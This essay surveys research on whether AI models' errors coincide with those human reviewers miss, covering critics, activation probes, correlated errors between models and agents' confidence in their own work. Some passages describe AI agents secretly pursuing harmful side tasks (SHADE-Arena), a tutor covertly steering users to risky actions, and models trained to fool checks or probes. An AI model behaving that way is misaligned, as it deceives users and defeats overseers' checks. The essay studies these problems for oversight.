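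Some questions within a source are harder than others, which probably accounts for much of what remains. Another possible cause is that some people copied errors much like GPT-5-mini's from a chatbot, since they were allowed to consult AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively.

### Flagged and unflagged errors

So far, this only shows that people and the model tend to be wrong on the same questions. Xu and colleagues also give enough detail to work out whether people miss the errors that the model fails to flag. For their tests of AI assistance, they picked the questions with the lowest confidence, 10% from each source and 20% from the puzzles. The test data contained 122 of these. If we treat them as flagged and assume they are among the 952 test questions, which is consistent with the counts for each source, we get the following.

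| | Flagged | Unflagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 122 | 830 | 952 |
| Model's errors | 76 | 220 | 296 |
| People also wrong | 57 (75%) | 154 (70%) | 211 (71%) |

If the model's failure to flag an error were independent of people missing it, we would expect 157 shared misses, or 155 after adjusting for the different mix of tasks in the two groups. The actual number is 154. People missed the model's errors about equally often whether or not the model had flagged them, so there was essentially no overlap beyond chance.

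The model was even slightly less confident, on average, on errors that people also made (0.52) than on errors that people avoided (0.65). Pooling probably contributes to this difference too, because the hardest sources lower both confidence and human accuracy. But the difference is also what we would expect if most shared errors here are like the hard integral, which leaves both the model and the reviewer unsure, and few are like the popular myth.

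People failed on 70% of the unflagged errors, so an absence of overlap doesn't mean that they catch most of them. If a right answer counts as a catch, confidence-triggered review would leave 277 of the 296 errors (the 220 unflagged ones and the 57 flagged ones that people also got wrong). Full review would leave 211. That is 66 fewer, or about one for every 13 extra questions reviewed, but people would also reject 244 correct answers.

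In these figures, a wrong answer counts as a missed error, which is only roughly right. Many of the questions had several options or no fixed options, so a person could reach a different wrong answer from the model's and might still have rejected the model's. But seeing an answer can also change people's minds. When Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers to the low-confidence questions, people adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time even when the model was wrong.

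### Questions that people can't judge

The 122 low-confidence questions were hard for both the raters and the model. Individual raters without help were right only 28.4% of the time on these questions, while the same pool of raters was right 43.5% of the time across all the test questions. The model was right on 37.7% of the low-confidence questions.

Replacing the model's answer with a single rater's on all 122 items would have corrected about 15 of the model's 76 errors and made about 26 of its 46 correct answers wrong. A majority vote of the raters was correct on 35.2% of these items, which was better than a single rater but worse than the model. In the fact-checking study, replacing the model's answers with a single rater's corrected 68 errors and introduced 49.

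The difference depends on what people can do with the questions they are given. Raters in the fact-checking study had to decide whether one sentence was accurate, and the answer was often on the web. In Xu and colleagues' data, people's majority vote was right on none of the 11 low-confidence questions from Humanity's Last Exam. But on the 20 from FACTS Search, which people could look up, the majority was right on nine and the model on six. Those three extra questions account for all of the improvement from 86.7% to 88.3% on that source, one of only two where the basic combination helped.

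A company that flags low-confidence outputs may therefore be sending its reviewers the ones they are least able to check. It might see their poor results and conclude that human review adds little, when the same people could have caught more errors in other outputs. Experts would presumably do better on the science questions, but all the raters in this study were laypeople.

### Where people could help most

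Xu and colleagues write that human and AI errors are "systematically non-overlapping across task types", but also that many of the questions the model got wrong were hard for people too. They base the first claim on the questions that only the model or only people got right. Those questions show what each is better at, but they exclude the 211 that both got wrong. Both claims can be true if people share most of the model's errors and the rest follow a pattern.

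The pattern is plausible but rests on few examples. In web research, people did well on questions that needed a single search, such as which film produced by Catherine Deneuve is the oldest, while the model did well on questions that required linking several facts. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor secretly tries to get a user to do something risky. People noticed when the tutor steered the conversation towards a researcher's email address, and the model flagged suspicious links. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent may carry out a harmful task alongside its assigned one. People recognised behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the model detected wrong amounts in routine transactions.

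People correctly answered 28 of the 49 questions the model got wrong in the three deception sources (57%), compared with 57 of 247 in the other sources (23%). SHADE-Arena was the only source where people did better on the questions the model got wrong than on those it got right, but the model made only 27 errors there, so the difference could be due to chance.

On these tasks, the model's confidence was barely better than chance at identifying its errors. Xu and colleagues tried 39 versions of the confidence measure, and the best had an AUROC of 0.52. Only three of the model's 49 errors were among the low-confidence questions, and people answered 27 of the other 46 correctly. This is close to the reverse case in the earlier arithmetic, where reviewers could catch most of the unflagged errors.

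Asking people about individual steps didn't solve the problem. In another test, the model split each question into smaller ones and answered them, with human help wherever its confidence was below 80%. In one conversation, the tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten questions about gardening, on topics such as weeds, groundcover and how to keep cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people who might have recognised the deception weren't asked about it. With this method, the system got all 17 low-confidence deception questions wrong.

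### The best policy for confident cases

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) explain why automating the cases where a model is confident can be the best policy, even if people can catch some of its confident errors. They had people classify statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false with help from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They used the probability the model gave to "true" as its assessment, after calibrating it against the correct labels.

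Let $x$ be the calibrated probability that a statement is true. Automation is right with probability $\max(x,1-x)$. Let $V(x)$ be the probability that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing $x$. To maximise accuracy, a designer should automate a case when

$$\max(x,1-x)>V(x)$$

and otherwise give it to a person.

A perfectly rational person would never meet this condition, because they could always follow the model and would depart from it only with good reason. But Agarwal and colleagues estimated $V$ from 45,030 judgments by 1,501 people and found that people did meet it, doing worse than the model whenever $x$ was below 0.33 or above 0.69. The researchers attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they themselves had found. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true.

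When the model is least certain, at $x=0.5$, it is no better than a coin flip, but people were right 62% of the time, so they must have had information the model lacked. The best policy therefore automates the cases where the model is confident and sends people the cases where $x$ is between 0.33 and 0.69. Its predicted accuracy is 75.1%, compared with 73.3% for full automation and 73.5% if people decide every case with the model's help. Hiding the model's number from people on the cases they receive lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points. In a second experiment, the accuracy of all five policies tested was within 1.6 points of what had been predicted.

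But the policy is compatible with people catching confident errors. When the model is 90% confident, one verdict in ten is wrong, and a person might catch most of those. Automation is still more accurate if the person also overturns enough correct verdicts, since accuracy here counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed error. A company might weigh them differently. If a reviewer's objection only leads to a further test, a false alarm takes some time, and reviewers can be worth having even if they are less accurate than the model.

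The gain from involving people also shrinks as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues used their estimate of $V$ to predict what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would send people a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They made this prediction without new human participants, by assuming that people would respond to GPT-5.6 Sol's assessments as they did to GPT-4o's.

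### How different the errors are

The three studies suggest similarly weak correlations, although they measure slightly different things. Agarwal and colleagues found that the probability estimates of people working without AI help correlated with the model's at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The correlations derived above are about 0.10 for the low-confidence sentences in the fact-checking study and 0.16 within the sources that Xu and colleagues used.

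Even a weak correlation can matter. If a person and a model are each 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.16, the formula given earlier puts the chance that both are wrong at $0.04+0.16\times0.16$, or about 6.6%. The person then fails on about a third of the model's errors, rather than the fifth expected if their errors were independent. The person still gets about two thirds of them right, but would get none right if the two failed on exactly the same items.

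People may catch fewer errors once they know how confident the model is. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people spent about 40% less time on a statement, and searched less, when the model was certain than when its confidence was 50%. So even if a person working alone would miss flagged and unflagged errors equally often, showing them a high confidence score could make them miss more of the unflagged ones. A company that audits its unflagged outputs therefore has reason to hide the score from its auditors.

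### Judges and reviewers

All three studies compare two judges answering the same question. None had reviewers check a model's work before and after the model was trained on human approval. A person who answers a question alone never sees the model's wrong answer, so a convincing argument for it can't mislead them. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers to the same questions after such training. That could happen even if people and models made completely independent errors when answering separately.

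The deception conversations come closest to testing people against persuasive errors. Xu and colleagues counted a Web of Lies conversation as deceptive only if a user had given up a correct answer, or become much less confident in it, after talking to a dishonest assistant, so every deceptive conversation in that set had already swayed a user. The raters, by majority vote, still judged 73% of the conversations correctly, honest ones included, and were right on seven of the model's 11 errors. But Xu and colleagues asked the raters outright whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious, while the original users had no such warning. A reviewer checking an ordinary answer is probably in much the same position as those users.

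## The case that other checks catch what both miss

An error counts as a shared miss when one confidence signal fails to flag it and one reviewer, working without help, overlooks it. The leap-day bug could get past both, but the company would find it by running the function on 29 February. Overlap between the model's misses and the reviewer's would matter much less if a third check failed on different errors.

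Nobody reviews unflagged outputs, so the third check has to run on them automatically. It also has to do more than flag errors. In the earlier strong-overlap example, a better signal might flag all 40 errors that the model left unflagged, but the same reviewer would still approve 36 of them. To catch those 36, the company has to show the reviewer what is wrong, for example with a failing test, or send the output to a more capable reviewer.

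### Critics trained on planted bugs

A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and describes what is wrong with the answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. Saunders and colleagues had already trained critics in 2022, but theirs were smaller and trained without RLHF.

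Human ratings are a poor way to train a critic if the raters miss the same bugs as everyone else, because they may not recognise a correct critique of a bug they haven't noticed. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to plant bugs in ChatGPT's code and write an explanation of each one. They asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the code, already knowing which bug a good critique should find. The researchers used these rankings to train their critic with RLHF. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, although only GPT-4 evaluated those critics.

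Other contractors reviewed the same code by hand. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when asked for critiques, both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews and didn't know some of the Python libraries. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had only ten minutes per program, but these results suggest that they wouldn't have caught everything even with more time.

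McAleese and colleagues also tested whether the critic could find errors that people had missed. They ran it on a large set of mostly non-code answers from ChatGPT's training data, each of which a human rater had marked as flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

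The critic may have raised the figure both by picking out suspicious answers and by telling contractors what to look for. Contractors may also have believed some critiques that were wrong. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed people to rate the same suspicious answers without the critiques. Still, the critic probably helped people find many errors that the first rater had missed. Approval training on the original ratings would have rewarded those errors. We don't know how many of them ChatGPT also failed to flag, because the experiment didn't record its confidence in its answers.

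A critic trained on planted bugs mostly learns about bugs that people can think of. A contractor who never thinks about leap years won't plant a leap-year bug in a subscription function. But if one contractor does think of it, the critic could learn to look for it in every program. The programs in this experiment were also short, and the researchers didn't test bugs spread across many lines or files.

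Critics also raise false alarms. CriticGPT invented more bugs than people did and made more trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust this by generating up to 28 critiques and choosing the one with the best reward score plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. With a larger bonus, the critic found more real bugs but also invented more. Contractors who edited the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. However, a reviewer who would have missed a bug without help might also delete a correct comment about it. The web quotes that helped Jain and colleagues' raters are easier to verify than a critic's comments, because a person can read the page.

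### Planted errors in research papers

General-purpose models can be much worse at finding errors if nobody asks them to check. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. One error changed a speed-up from "2.25×" to "2.5×" in one place but left the original number in the results. Others reversed a conclusion or contradicted a figure. Each paper still contained the evidence against its errors, so a careful reader could have found them.

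Two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers. When given an ordinary request for a review, they detected 12.1% of the errors but none of the reversed trends. When told to check numbers against the results and claims against the figures, they detected 22.2% of the errors. Giving them the figures made detection worse, and half of the reviews written without access to the figures still described them.

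The models differed in what they caught. With only the text and the ordinary request, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen found 1%. Alharbi suggests using different models together for this reason. But even with the instruction to verify, they found only 25% and 22% of all errors in the text-only reviews. One review from each would find at most 47% on average, even if the two never found the same error.

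Nobody in the study tried to find the same 145 errors by hand, so we don't know how many of the models' misses people would share. Pixtral-Large also both proposed the planted errors and judged whether the reviews had found them, though a human check of 63 judgments agreed with it 92% of the time. Newer models may do much better. The improvement from the instruction is probably the more useful result, since it shows that the models missed some errors simply because they hadn't looked for them.

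### What the model's activations add

A model might state high confidence in a wrong answer even though its activations differ from those that produce its correct answers. A system that reads the activations could then flag the error.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers had the model answer trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer again, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a new one. They recorded the activations at the line break just after the original answer, before the model had processed the request to check that answer.

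When checking its answers, the model rejected just under a third of the wrong ones. When asked for a new answer, it also changed about 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. A system that flagged every answer the model rejected or changed would therefore catch about half of its errors. But the model had usually stated lower confidence in the errors it later rejected, so a system that already used stated confidence would gain less from these checks.

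A probe on the activations predicted which errors the model would reject with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of stated confidence and token probability. This suggests that the model had largely settled on its verdict before it read the request to check its answer. When the researchers replaced the answer's representation with an average, the model lost almost all of its ability to detect errors. Restoring only the activations at the line break recovered about three quarters of that ability.

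However, the probe predicts the model's verdict, which can be wrong. Its score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model endorsed or rejected the answer, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. If the model has learned a false fact and firmly endorses it, this probe will probably not flag the error. Still, a probe did detect some information beyond the verdict. Among the errors the model endorsed, it had an AUROC of 0.87 for predicting which ones the model would later change, compared with 0.56 for the other signals.

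The researchers also tested how well the model could judge wrong answers from elsewhere. They measured this with

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of correct answers the model accepts, $F$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A $d'$ of zero means that the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and higher values mean that it distinguishes them better.

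On 1,929 questions, Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers ($d'$ = 1.78) but only 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o ($d'$ = 2.57). The questions also differed in difficulty, so this gap doesn't necessarily show that Gemma favours its own answers. Its own errors were all on questions it had failed to answer correctly, while GPT-4o wrote wrong answers for every question, including the many that Gemma could answer. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right more than 80% of the time if the original was GPT-4o's, but only about a third of the time if it was Gemma's own.

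A fairer comparison would show the model another model's errors on questions that both got wrong. If the model detected those errors more easily than its own, that would be better evidence that producing an answer makes it harder to detect the errors in it.

### Reading an answer with a second model

Tan and colleagues used a second model to look for self-consistent errors, which a model repeats however often we sample. Their method, a cross-model probe, works as follows:

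1. Train a probe on the first model's activations at the end of its answer, to predict whether the answer is wrong.
2. Give the question and the same answer to a second model, and train another probe on its activations.
3. Combine the two error scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, into $(1-\lambda)s_1+\lambda s_2$, choosing the weight $\lambda$ that works best on a separate set of questions.

The second model never answers the question. It only processes the first model's answer.

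This improved the detection of self-consistent errors for all four models tested. AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.08 when training and testing used the same dataset, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when one used science questions and the other trivia. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, it rose from 0.79 to 0.87 with same-dataset training and from 0.73 to 0.83 with cross-dataset training.

Some of the gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge. For errors made by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 on its own and 0.879 when combined with the first model. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best combination used nothing from the first model. But a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters also helped. Its probe scored 0.813, below the first model's 0.825, yet the combination scored 0.845, so the two models must have contained partly different information about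 which answers were wrong.

The method's main weakness for our purposes is that it produces only a number. It could flag a popular myth, but a reviewer who believes the myth would still approve it. A flag is more useful if it leads to a search or test that produces new evidence.

### When the second model is wrong too

A second model is less useful if it makes the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

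Choosing a model from another company helped only a little. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than similar models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where the paper's regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both missed. On the Hugging Face data, accuracy had a smaller effect, and sharing a company or basic architecture had a somewhat larger one.

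Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. More accurate models naturally agree more often, because they are both right more often. The researchers corrected for this with

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, given the probabilities they assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A value of zero means no more agreement than independence predicts. The value rose with accuracy, even when they compared only models from different developers. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. It was also stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which raises the possibility that this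 later training contributes to it.

These results can be reconciled with Tan and colleagues' finding that two models rarely shared self-consistent errors. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, with just three wrong answers to choose from, whereas Tan and colleagues' stricter comparison used open questions and included those that the second model got right.

Correlated errors weaken a check that compares two models' answers, but the check can still catch most errors. Suppose a company flags every answer on which a second model disagrees with the first. If the second model is also wrong on half of the first model's errors, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the check misses 30% of the first model's errors and flags the other 70%.

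Majority voting can fail even when disagreement between models would be a useful warning. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so some other model gave the right answer on about 83% of the best model's errors. A company that flagged every disagreement would catch those errors, but it would probably also flag a large share of the correct answers.

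A model acting as a judge may also accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. In Goel and colleagues' example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was 41% accurate and the Llama model 51%. If the small model was no more accurate without answer options, the judge accepted at least half of its wrong answers.

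This also affects studies of overlap, because a researcher who uses a model to judge which outputs are wrong may miss the errors that the judge shares with the model under test. Both papers recommend accounting for similarity or checking judges against ground truth.

### Errors in expert-written problems

A benchmark's official answers can be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all or nearly all of 37 models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of those seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Some of the errors that models appear to share are therefore correct answers that the benchmark marks as wrong. Seven questions out of more than 12,000 are too few to explain the correlations above, but they show that models can sometimes expose errors that human question-writers missed.

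FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted, is a larger example. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, reported in a note of 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. The corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

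So expert vetting had missed a great many errors, which a different kind of check helped find. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so reviewers have a strong reason to trust the author's answer. Models can attempt the same problem many times at much lower cost, and people can then focus on the cases where something looks wrong.

This case is stronger evidence that experts miss errors than that they miss the same errors as a model. The errors were in problems written by people, and no model's confidence decided whether anyone reviewed them, so these weren't shared misses in our sense. People also reviewed the AI's flags, so we shouldn't conclude that AI found all the errors by itself. The two percentages may not count the same things, since the first covers only fatal errors.

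### Checks used as training targets

Once a company has a check that catches shared misses, it will be tempted to train the model to pass it. Suppose a critic catches 30 of the 36 shared misses in the strong-overlap example. As with human ratings, training could fix those 30, leaving 6 shared misses, or replace them with errors the critic also misses, leaving 36. The critic would flag nothing in either case, so the company would need a different check to find out which had happened.

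A check survives this pressure better if the model can't change the verdict without fixing the error. Stated confidence holds up poorly because the model can change it just by writing a different number. According to the literature review in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that models' judgments of their own answers stayed calibrated after training on example answers, but that reinforcement learning and a related method that trains directly on preferences made the models overconfident.

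Developers could reward a model for reporting its own faults, but they would need to know which reports are true. If raters confirm only the faults they can recognise, the model has no incentive to report the ones they miss. It may even lose reward for doing so, because a rater who can't see the fault may treat the report as a false alarm. Developers can avoid this problem by planting errors, since they then know what the model should report, but the model might learn to report only faults that resemble the planted ones.

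The model has no such direct control over its activations, but training can change them. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* suggests using the internal signal as a reward when training models to reason. That might improve their answers, but it could also make the signal less reliable, because a model could learn to produce activations that score well without its answers becoming more accurate. Wen and colleagues' probe failed even though nobody had trained the model to fool it.

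Using a second model as the judge in training could make the two models' errors more alike. If the judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself, training rewards the first model for giving them. A company that wants to audit the trained model should therefore use a judge that had no part in the training, preferably one whose errors the company has compared with ground truth.

Running the code is more robust, because a program can't pass a test by looking sensible, but it only reveals bugs that the tests trigger. The subscription function fails so rarely that a thousand random start dates would miss the bug about half the time, whereas testing every date in a four-year cycle would always trigger it. Even if the model has learned to pass a fixed set of tests, dates the company chooses afterwards are still an independent check. Someone also has to specify what counts as a failure.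 The rule is simple here, because every expiry date must exist, but there is no comparable rule for whether advice is sound.

Mathematics has an especially strict check in Lean, a programming language that lets software verify every step of a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models. According to the blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, three were later withdrawn, none of which had a Lean proof. Three cases are too few to show how much difference Lean made, but they fit what we would expect, since a reader has to notice the errors in an ordinary written proof.

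Even Lean checks only the formal version of a proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have produced two different proofs. Lean's approval of the code therefore didn't establish that the paper's argument was right, and training a model only to satisfy Lean wouldn't reward it for making the two match.

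## Whether overlap grows as outputs become longer and harder

Most of the evidence so far comes from short outputs, such as an answer to a question or a small program. People now also give models work that takes hours or days, and opinions differ most about this longer work. One view is that the model and the reviewer both fail to catch errors in long, difficult work, because neither can keep track of every step. The other is that a model working near the limit of its ability fails differently each time, so repeated sampling exposes its errors to the reviewer.

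### Bias and variance

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times. Write each answer as a list $f$ of probabilities for the options, and let $y$ be the list with a 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. If $\bar f$ is the average of the model's answers, its average squared error splits into two parts:

$$E\|y-f\|^2=\|y-\bar f\|^2+E\|\bar f-f\|^2.$$

The first part is the squared bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the right one. The second is the variance, which measures how much the answers scatter around their average. The right answer $y$ appears only in the bias, so a system that samples answers without access to $y$ can estimate the variance but not the bias. Sample inconsistency therefore can't detect self-consistent errors.

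Here is how the split works if there are four options and A is correct.

| The model answers | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A and B equally often | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |

Ten samples would almost certainly reveal disagreement in the second and third cases, but never in the first. In the third case, the formula still counts two thirds of the error as bias because the average answer is far from A. The variance share can therefore be much lower than the share of errors that sampling would flag.

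### How the split changes with difficulty

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this split for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each item.

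Across these tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. Variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

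A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, offers another explanation for that comparison. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can make more of them look plausible. The scatter would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. The cause matters for claims about how AI systems think, but less for review triggered by a model's confidence, because sampling would expose the disagreement either way.

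The results for model size are weaker. As Qwen3 models got larger, the variance share fell on easy questions and stayed flat or rose on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. The LessWrong user RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the share fell or didn't change with size in most of the experiments, and that the paper's abstract emphasises the exceptions. The paper's team agreed in a reply that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The result on easy questions fits the earlier finding that self-consistent errors make up a larger share of errors in larger models.

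### More variance and more bias

These results partly support the optimistic view, since they suggest that sampling can flag a larger share of errors on hard work than on easy work. But on the science questions, bias also increased with the length of reasoning, though more slowly than variance did.

Suppose a model makes 10 errors on 100 easy questions. Six are consistent, meaning the model repeats them each time it is sampled, and 4 are scattered. On 100 hard questions it makes 50 errors, 20 consistent and 30 scattered. If sampling flags all the scattered errors and none of the consistent ones, the share of errors flagged rises from 40% to 60%. But a company that moved from the easy questions to the hard ones would have 20 unflagged errors instead of 6.

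Sampling in practice may also reveal less variance than the study found. For the multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and drew three answers with each. Their variance therefore includes changes caused by the prompt, which a company would miss if it sent the same prompt every time. And if a model is right 60% of the time on a hard question, its samples will disagree whether or not the first answer was right. The rule would then flag nearly all hard work, which would leave few errors unflagged but save reviewers little time.

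Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance fell in proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. A company that uses averaging or voting to improve its outputs therefore mostly removes errors it could have detected by comparing samples, and is left with the errors that are consistent across samples.

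The study also provides the least evidence about errors that approval training might create. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined targets, for which they believe the models' training objectives weren't meaningfully wrong. They worry that where an objective is wrong, the bias it causes will come to dominate as models improve. Training a model on the approval of raters who overlook certain errors gives it a wrong objective in this sense. No people reviewed the answers, so the study can't show which errors reviewers would have missed.

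### One confidence estimate for fifty steps

Length is a problem even if no single step is hard. If each step has an independent 1% chance of containing a fault, the chance that 50 steps contain at least one is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%.$$

A well-calibrated model would give such an output a confidence of 61%. With a threshold of 80%, the rule would flag every output of 23 steps or more, so people would have to review all the long outputs without knowing which step to check. If the model instead gave 95% regardless of length, nobody would review any of them.

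Reviewers have a similar problem. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all faults and rejects any output where they find one. Among the outputs they approve, 0.5% of those with one step contain a fault, compared with 22% of those with 50 steps. This assumes that the reviewer checks the fiftieth step as carefully as the first, which is optimistic if they spend the same hour on a 50-step output as on a one-step output.

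Faults in real work probably aren't independent. The reply to RobertM distinguishes how errors vary across samples from how they cluster within a single transcript. If one early mistake typically leads to four more, and an average of 1% of steps are faulty, only about 10% of 50-step outputs contain faults. A reviewer has five chances to notice that something is wrong in each of those outputs. But if the later faults all follow logically from the first, each step may look fine when checked against the one before it.

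Overlap does not have to grow as outputs get longer. Suppose that half of 100 errors are in short outputs and half in long ones, and that reviewers would miss 20% of the short-output errors and 80% of the long-output ones, whether or not the model flags them. If the confidence signal leaves 20% of the short-output errors and 60% of the long-output ones unflagged, there are 40 unflagged errors, and reviewers would miss 26 of them. If it leaves 60% and 20% unflagged instead, there are still 40 unflagged errors, but reviewers would miss only 14. If the two kinds of miss were independent across all 100 errors, they would share 20 in both cases. Overlap therefore depends on whether the model becomes less confident on the long, faulty outputs that reviewers find hardest.

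Sampling could provide that signal, but whole outputs are hard to compare. Two correct programs may share no lines, and two correct proofs may take different routes, so almost any two long outputs differ in harmless ways. A useful comparison has to look at individual claims or at what the outputs do. For the software repairs, Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests each attempt passed and ignored differences in the code. A company could likewise run several sampled versions of the subscription function on the same start dates. If only some versions handle 29 February correctly, their results for that date will differ. If they all simply add one to the year, their results will agree on every date and the comparison will miss the error.

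Checking claims separately can also miss a fault in how they fit together. A research report might describe each experiment accurately and still draw a conclusion that the experiments don't support.

### How confident agents are in their own work

Repeating long work many times is expensive, so a company may rely on a single estimate of whether the work succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues collected such estimates for coding agents and found that they can be badly wrong. The coding tasks required changes to an average of 107 lines across about four files. Some of the estimating agents monitored the work in progress, and others received only the finished patch.

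| Model | Tasks actually solved | Estimate after a quarter of the work | Estimate after three quarters | Estimate from the finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The agents' confidence fell as they watched more of the work, but it fell on both successful and failed attempts, and average confidence for the two stayed within five percentage points of each other. This gives little support to the optimistic view, because the lower confidence did not help in deciding which patches to review.

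Agents that saw only the finished patch were much more confident. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the agent on how the code looks. This could lead agents and people to miss the same errors, because human reviewers usually see the finished patch too and might find the same things reassuring. But no people reviewed the patches in the study, so we don't know how many of the failures they would have caught.

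Telling the agents to look for bugs helped somewhat. They gave 45% of failing patches an estimate of 70% or higher, down from 72% without the instruction. In one case, an ordinary reviewing agent gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change that added a field to a search. The bug-hunting agent gave it 25% because it noticed that a later part of the program would leave the field out of the results. However, the instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount for failing and passing patches. It lowered the other two models' estimates more for failing patches, but the differences could have been due to chance.

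Comparing several models' predictions didn't reveal much doubt either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-hunting prompt, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

Newer work tries to build better signals for agents. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent's confidence at each step should predict whether the whole task will succeed, because several next steps may be good, with no clear way to mark one as correct. It also warns that a score pooled over many tasks mixes the ability to predict failure with the effects of depth and difficulty. For example, a signal could get a good AUROC by assigning low confidence to long tasks, even if it didn't separate good long outputs from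 bad ones. That signal would still reduce overlap, but only by sending most long work to reviewers.

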